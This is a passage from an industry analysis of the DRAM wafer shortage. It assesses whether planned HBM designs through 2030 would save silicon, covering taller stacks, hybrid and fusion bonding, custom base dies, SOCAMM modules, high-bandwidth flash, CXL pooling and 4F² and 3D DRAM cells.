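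A large enough fall in DDR5 prices would also make HBM the better use of a wafer. At HBM's reported 2027 price of $36.10 per gigabyte, and ignoring its extra cost, this would happen once DDR5 fell below about $12 per gigabyte at a trade ratio of 3, or $10.60 at 3.4. Makers would then want to shift wafers back to HBM, which would slow the fall in DDR5 prices, provided AI companies were still buying.

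## Planned designs to 2030 and whether they would save silicon

New factories will add wafers starting in 2027. New designs could also ease the shortage if they got more HBM out of each wafer or let AI companies manage with less of it. Most of the designs that memory makers showed in 2026 are instead meant mainly to make HBM faster, taller or cooler.

### The limits on taller stacks

HBM stacks could grow from 16 layers to 20 or more, 황 reports. Extra layers give an accelerator more memory without taking more room beside the processor. But JEDEC limits an HBM4 stack to 775 micrometres, which keeps it level with the processor. Lee Jae-sik of SK hynix explained at Hot Chips that manufacturers grind the processor and the stacks down to bare silicon before attaching the cold plate that cools the package, so that the plate touches both, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding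 HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*.

SK hynix thins the dies in its 16-high HBM4 to around 50 micrometres and halves the gaps between them compared with a 12-high stack. The dies must be thinner than 50 micrometres, since sixteen at that thickness would measure 800 micrometres, which is over the height limit. The limit allows 46 micrometres per layer, including the gap, in a 16-high stack, and would allow only 37 in a 20-high stack. The industry is discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-high stacks, but even 900 would allow only 43 per layer, so makers would still have to thin the dies further.

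Taller stacks also lose more silicon in assembly. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-high stack needs 4% more wafers per working bit than a 16-high one. If the 20-high stack's thinner dies cut its success rate to 98% per layer, it needs 28% more.

Heat also limits how tall the stack can be. According to TrendForce's account of Sreeramaneni's talk, the bottom layers produce most of the heat and the cold plate is on top, so the heat has to travel through the whole stack. Thinner dies make this harder because they leave the stack with proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly. SK hynix puts the rise in thermal burden at 2.2 times over the generations it showed. Hot DRAM also loses its charge faster, so the chip has to refresh it more often and has less time for reading data.

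SK hynix, in a design called iHBM, and Samsung, with its Heat Path Block, both plan to use special blocks to draw heat away from the hot spots. Lee said SK hynix can't add the blocks to any generation already in design, which rules out HBM4 and probably HBM4E. ServeTheHome reported that Micron's options include liquid cooling and different solder and moulding materials. Cooler memory can run faster, but cooling doesn't increase the number of bits on each wafer. At most, a few dies that fail a test at high temperature might pass at a lower one.

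### Joining dies without solder

In today's stacks, tiny solder bumps connect the dies. SK hynix stacks all the dies, melts the solder in one step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Hybrid bonding uses no bumps. The manufacturer polishes each die until its copper pads and the insulation around them are almost perfectly flat. It then presses two dies together so that the insulation sticks, and heats them until the copper expands and fuses. If each gap in a 16-high stack were 8 micrometres (an invented figure), closing them all would free 128 micrometres, enough to make every die 7.5 micrometres thicker.

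Makers keep postponing hybrid bonding. Samsung committed in May 2025 to using it for HBM4, but the higher limit on stack height removed the immediate need. Lee doesn't expect it to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 at the earliest. If HBM5 follows HBM4 after four years, as HBM4 followed HBM3, it will arrive around 2030. SK hynix has reportedly ordered its first production system for hybrid bonding for about $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

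Micron is developing fusion bonding, which joins the insulating surfaces of the dies directly. TrendForce, citing Wccftech, reports that it allows contacts less than 10 micrometres apart and reduces the insulating layers between dies, so heat escapes more easily. Manufacturers usually bond whole wafers this way, so they can't leave out the bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults fall at random, only 43% of eight-die stacks contain eight good dies. Unless Micron bonds single dies or can repair most faults, fusion bonding could waste more silicon than it saves.

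Finer contacts would save silicon if the TSVs also moved closer together. Halving their spacing to 20 micrometres would cut the area they occupy in SK hynix's HBM4 from about 32 square millimetres per die to 8. A die of 140 square millimetres would shrink by 17%, and a trade ratio of 3.4 would fall to 2.8. That is the best case, because the TSVs probably occupy less than 32 square millimetres now.

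The saving also depends on yield, because a speck of dust between two flat surfaces can keep the copper pads apart. If the success rate per layer dropped from 99% to 98%, a 16-high stack would need 18% more wafers, which would cancel almost the whole gain. And makers may prefer to fit more TSVs into the same area, as Samsung did when it moved its HBM to the 1c node.

### Base dies made to order

Samsung wants to move functions such as the memory controller from the processor into the base die, and calls the result custom HBM, or cHBM. Samsung designer Sangwook Han presented the plan in three phases at Hot Chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*. The first phase is meant to free space on the processor for more arithmetic, and later versions would do some of the computing inside the memory stack.

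Micron plans something similar with TSMC for HBM4E, but the first version will have a standard base die, with customised ones later, according to must-charts (2026), an anonymous Korean summary of a Micron conference appearance. Borecraft, in *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, expects the custom dies to use processes as advanced as 3 nanometres. Wang (2026) observed in *Samsung pushes HBM toward logic, SK Hynix targets packaging* that SK hynix is concentrating more on packaging and heat.

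A more capable base die doesn't put more bits on a DRAM wafer. The only saving is the roughly 8% that SK hynix and Samsung already get by making the base die outside the memory factory. Computing in the base die shortens the distance data travels, but the data still has to leave the memory dies through the same banks and TSVs.

Custom base dies could make two problems worse. If a chip designer fills the freed space with arithmetic units and memory bandwidth stays the same, the gap between the processor's speed and that bandwidth widens. Each function added to the base die also produces heat at the bottom of the stack, farthest from the cold plate.

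JEDEC has published a standard for a cheaper variant of HBM4 called SPHBM4. Its base die sends data over fewer, faster wires, so the stack doesn't need a silicon interposer. SPHBM4 uses the same memory dies as HBM4, so it saves on packaging but not on DRAM wafers.

### Memory on top of the processor, or on its side

In Samsung's last phase, zHBM, the memory stack sits directly on the processor. Connections can then cover the whole underside of the stack instead of running out through the processor's edge and across an interposer, as they do today. Micron is developing two products of this kind, vertical HBM and a "vertical edge inference memory", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. The chip company d-Matrix has already presented an accelerator stacked on custom DRAM, with a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second per card, five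 times that of a Rubin GPU.

The memory stacks would fit on top of the processors. In Sreeramaneni's example package, eight stacks of 120 square millimetres each would cover 960 of the two GPUs' 1,716 square millimetres, leaving space for about six more. Cooling is much harder, because a large GPU can draw more than a kilowatt and its heat would have to pass through the memory. Designers might need shorter stacks or slower processors.

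Stacking memory on the processor would probably reduce the silicon needed for a given bandwidth, but not for a given capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that the banks of an HBM die could supply 16 times as much data as its data lines carry, so a designer could raise bandwidth substantially just by adding connections. But more connections require more through-silicon vias (TSVs), which take up area.

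Tom's Hardware reports that researchers have also proposed turning HBM on its side to deal with heat. If the dies stand upright like books on a shelf, each one reaches from the bottom of the stack to the top, and heat can flow along the silicon instead of crossing every layer. The design might also save silicon. If each die connected through its lower edge, power and signals wouldn't have to pass through its neighbours, and the die would need few TSVs or none.

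The geometry is difficult, though. An HBM4 die has 512 data pins, so fitting them in a single row along an 11-millimetre edge would require one every 21 micrometres, not counting power connections. A die of that size would also stand 14 times as high as the processor beside it, so designers would have to cut the dies into long, low strips or build a very different cooler. A product before 2030 seems unlikely.

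### Moving data out of HBM

Accelerators would need less HBM if some of their data could be stored elsewhere. A SOCAMM is a small replaceable module of low-power DRAM that sits near a server's central processor. It can hold the key-value caches of users who have paused, so that the caches can return to the GPU when those users continue. Micron shipped samples of a 256-gigabyte module in March 2026, according to Burke's *Can Micron’s Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA’s CPUs Outperform?* (2026). Borecraft's *Micron is selling every tier of AI memory at once* reports that SK hynix began mass production of a 192-gigabyte version in May. The modules use a third of the power of RDIMMs. Nvidia fits them to its Vera processor, and AMD and Qualcomm are reportedly exploring a square version.

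Micron tested the benefit of a third more memory using Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers and conversations of 500,000 tokens. The first word of an answer came 2.3 times as fast. Each conversation's cache takes up 164 gigabytes, so eight of the smaller modules hold nine conversations and eight of the larger ones hold twelve. Speed probably rose more than capacity because the GPU must recompute any cache that doesn't fit, which takes far longer than fetching it. Micron chose the test conditions, and Burke cautions that mixed workloads may gain less.

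Low-power DRAM also takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, Micron's managers said in June, according to Futurum Research. The cause isn't obvious, because Samsung's LPDDR5X stores about as many bits per square millimetre as Micron's 1-beta DRAM. Stricter testing for data centres may be part of it. Replacing HBM with low-power DRAM would still save wafers if the extra silicon is modest. For example, if low-power DRAM took 1.3 times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, a made-up figure, moving 100 gigabytes from HBM to low-power DRAM would free the wafer area of 170 gigabytes of DDR5.

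So far, however, the modules mostly add to the HBM rather than replace it. A Vera processor with eight 192-gigabyte modules has 1,536 gigabytes of low-power DRAM and works with two Rubin GPUs, which have 576 gigabytes of HBM between them. At a trade ratio of 3, that HBM takes the wafer area of 1,728 gigabytes of DDR5. If low-power DRAM takes more than about 1.1 times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the modules use more wafers than the HBM. Using 256-gigabyte modules instead would add 512 gigabytes per processor.

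High-bandwidth flash could replace more HBM. It would stack flash memory, the kind used in storage drives, in much the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson see potential for ten times HBM's capacity at similar bandwidth. Flash is slow to start a read and wears out with repeated writing, so it is a poor place for caches but a promising one for a model's weights, which rarely change. SanDisk, which is working on a common specification with SK hynix, planned its first samples for the second half of 2026.

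A model with 1.6 trillion 4-bit weights takes up 800 gigabytes. If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, moving those weights from HBM to flash would free enough wafer area to make 2,400 gigabytes of DDR5 for each copy of the model. Flash is made on different production lines, but must-charts reports that Micron expects it to stay scarce well beyond 2026 too. Micron already sells ordinary flash drives for storing idle caches with WEKA's software, according to Borecraft's *Micron GPU efficiency for AI inference with HBM*, but these drives are too slow to supply weights for every token.

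Servers can also share a pool of memory through a connection called Compute Express Link (CXL). TechInsights' *2026 Memory Outlook Report* forecasts that CXL will spread alongside HBM. If ten servers each have 1,000 gigabytes for their busiest moments but together never use more than 7,000 at once, a pool saves 3,000 gigabytes. A 16-lane link carries about 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, while Rubin's HBM delivers 150 times as much, so pooling mainly saves DDR5. Each gigabyte of DDR5 saved frees only a third as much wafer area as a gigabyte of HBM would.

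### Changing the memory cell

The remaining proposals change the DRAM cell, which HBM and DDR5 share. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. Today's cell is 3F long and 2F wide, or 6F². In a 4F² cell the transistor stands upright, so the cell measures 2F by 2F and takes a third less area. Samsung and SK hynix are researching such cells for nodes below 10 nanometres (이, 2026, *마이크론 “4F² D램은 신화일 뿐” 공식 포기… '3D D램·웨이퍼 본딩' 집중 승부수*). Tom's Hardware expects Micron's rivals to use them towards the end of the decade.

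Micron has given up on 4F² DRAM. Its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, told a webinar on 21 October 2026 that the density advantage was something of a myth, after more than 20 years of research had produced no workable path to smaller cells. Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM* reports that Micron also objected to the cost and complexity. The advantage disappears if the upright transistor needs features 22% wider, because a 4F² cell is then as large as today's. But CXMT, Samsung and SK hynix are still pursuing the design, so DeBoer was talking about something that only Micron's competitors will sell.

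Micron's next node, 1-delta, enters mass production in the second half of 2027 and should fit about 25% more bits than 1-gamma into the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. HBM4E reaches 1-gamma in the same year, so Micron's newest DDR5 will soon be a node ahead of its HBM again. A same-node trade ratio of 3.4 would then mean that Micron gives up about 4.3 bits of its newest DDR5 for each bit of HBM.

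The 1-epsilon node follows 1-delta and uses wafer bonding. 이 reports that Micron places two generations of 3D DRAM later, between the nodes it calls 1-zeta and 1-eta. 3D DRAM stacks layers of cells within a single die, as flash makers have done for years. If nodes keep arriving a little over two years apart, 1-epsilon will come around 2030 and 3D DRAM some years after that.

Wafer bonding in DRAM usually means building the cells on one wafer and the surrounding circuits on another, then joining the two. Manufacturers can use the process that suits each part, and the finished die has a smaller footprint.

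These changes would help HBM and DDR5 by different amounts. Suppose a DDR5 die measures 55 square millimetres and cells take up half of it, in line with Woo and colleagues' estimate. An HBM die of the same capacity measures 110 square millimetres, with the same 27.5 for cells, 20 for TSVs and 62.5 for other circuits. The split between TSVs and other circuits is invented for this example.

| Design | DDR5 die (mm²) | HBM die (mm²) | Area ratio |
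|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cells | 55 | 110 | 2.0 |
| 4F² cells, a third smaller | 46 | 101 | 2.2 |
| 3D DRAM, four times as many cells per area | 34 | 89 | 2.6 |
| Circuits on a second wafer, same size | 28 | 83 | 3.0 |
| Circuits on a second wafer, half the size | 28 | 51 | 1.9 |

The last two rows give the area on each of the two wafers, and the TSVs pass through both. Smaller cells shrink DDR5 more than HBM because cells make up half of the DDR5 die but only a quarter of the HBM die. The ratio would therefore rise, as it would with a newer node, but HBM would still need fewer wafers, so DDR5 buyers would be better off.

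Wafer bonding could help HBM either more or less than DDR5, depending on how dense the control circuits are. If they were no denser than today, DDR5 would gain far more, because HBM's control circuits take up so much area that they would determine the size of the die. If the circuits were half the size, HBM would gain slightly more than DDR5. Halving their size is plausible because circuits made with a logic process can be much denser than those on a DRAM wafer. Both wafer bonding and 3D DRAM add manufacturing steps, so a factory would process fewer wafers a month and lose part of the gain.

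### Whether the gap can close without a loss of performance

According to Tom's Hardware, Sreeramaneni thinks Micron cannot close the gap without giving up performance. This is almost certainly right if closing the gap means reaching a ratio of 1, because even in the most favourable row of the table, an HBM die is almost twice the size of a DDR5 die.

But makers can narrow the gap without slowing the memory, because part of the penalty comes from wasted silicon. With dies twice the size and a base die from a foundry, a relative yield of 0.75 gives a ratio of 2.7. Raising the yield to 0.9 would cut the ratio to 2.2 at the same speed. Closer TSVs and denser circuits could reduce it further. A maker that cut its ratio from 3 to 2.5 this way would have 20% more HBM to sell from the same wafers, which is a strong incentive during a shortage.

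Customers have mostly wanted more speed instead, as Nvidia did with HBM4. If they continue to prefer bandwidth to capacity, the ratio will stay high or rise, even where engineers could have saved silicon.

The table gives each design's likely effect on the number of DRAM wafers needed per bit of HBM, or on the amount of HBM buyers need.

| Design | Developers | Stage and date | What it mainly changes | Effect on silicon |
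|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks of 16 to 20 layers | All three makers | 16-high in qualification in August 2026; 20-high under discussion | Height, capacity per stack | Slightly more per bit; much more if yields fall |
| Heat blocks | SK hynix, Samsung | Probably HBM5 | Heat | Little or none |
| Hybrid bonding | SK hynix, Samsung | HBM5 at the earliest, around 2030 | Height, heat, possibly bits per area | Up to 17% less per bit, if yields hold |
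| Fusion bonding | Micron | In development | Heat, speed, possibly bits per area | Uncertain; depends on yield |
| Custom base dies | Samsung, Micron with TSMC | Micron's standard version in 2027, custom ones later | Speed, space on the processor | About 8% less for Micron, none for the others |
| zHBM and vertical HBM | Samsung, Micron | In development | Speed | Less per unit of bandwidth, probably not per bit |
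| HBM on its side | Researchers | Research | Heat, possibly bits per area | Possibly less per bit |
| SOCAMM | Micron, SK hynix | In production in 2026 | Amount of HBM needed | A saving only where it replaces HBM |
| High-bandwidth flash | SanDisk, SK hynix | Samples planned for late 2026 | Amount of HBM needed | Potentially a large saving |
| Pooled memory (CXL) | Several suppliers | Adoption under way | Amount of DDR5 needed | Small saving |
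| 4F² cells | Samsung, SK hynix, CXMT | Towards 2030 | Bits per area | About 8% less per bit, but a higher ratio |
| Wafer bonding in DRAM | Micron | 1-epsilon, around 2030 | Bits per area | Less per bit; the ratio could rise or fall |
| 3D DRAM | Micron and others | Micron's probably after 2030 | Bits per area | Less per bit, but probably a higher ratio |
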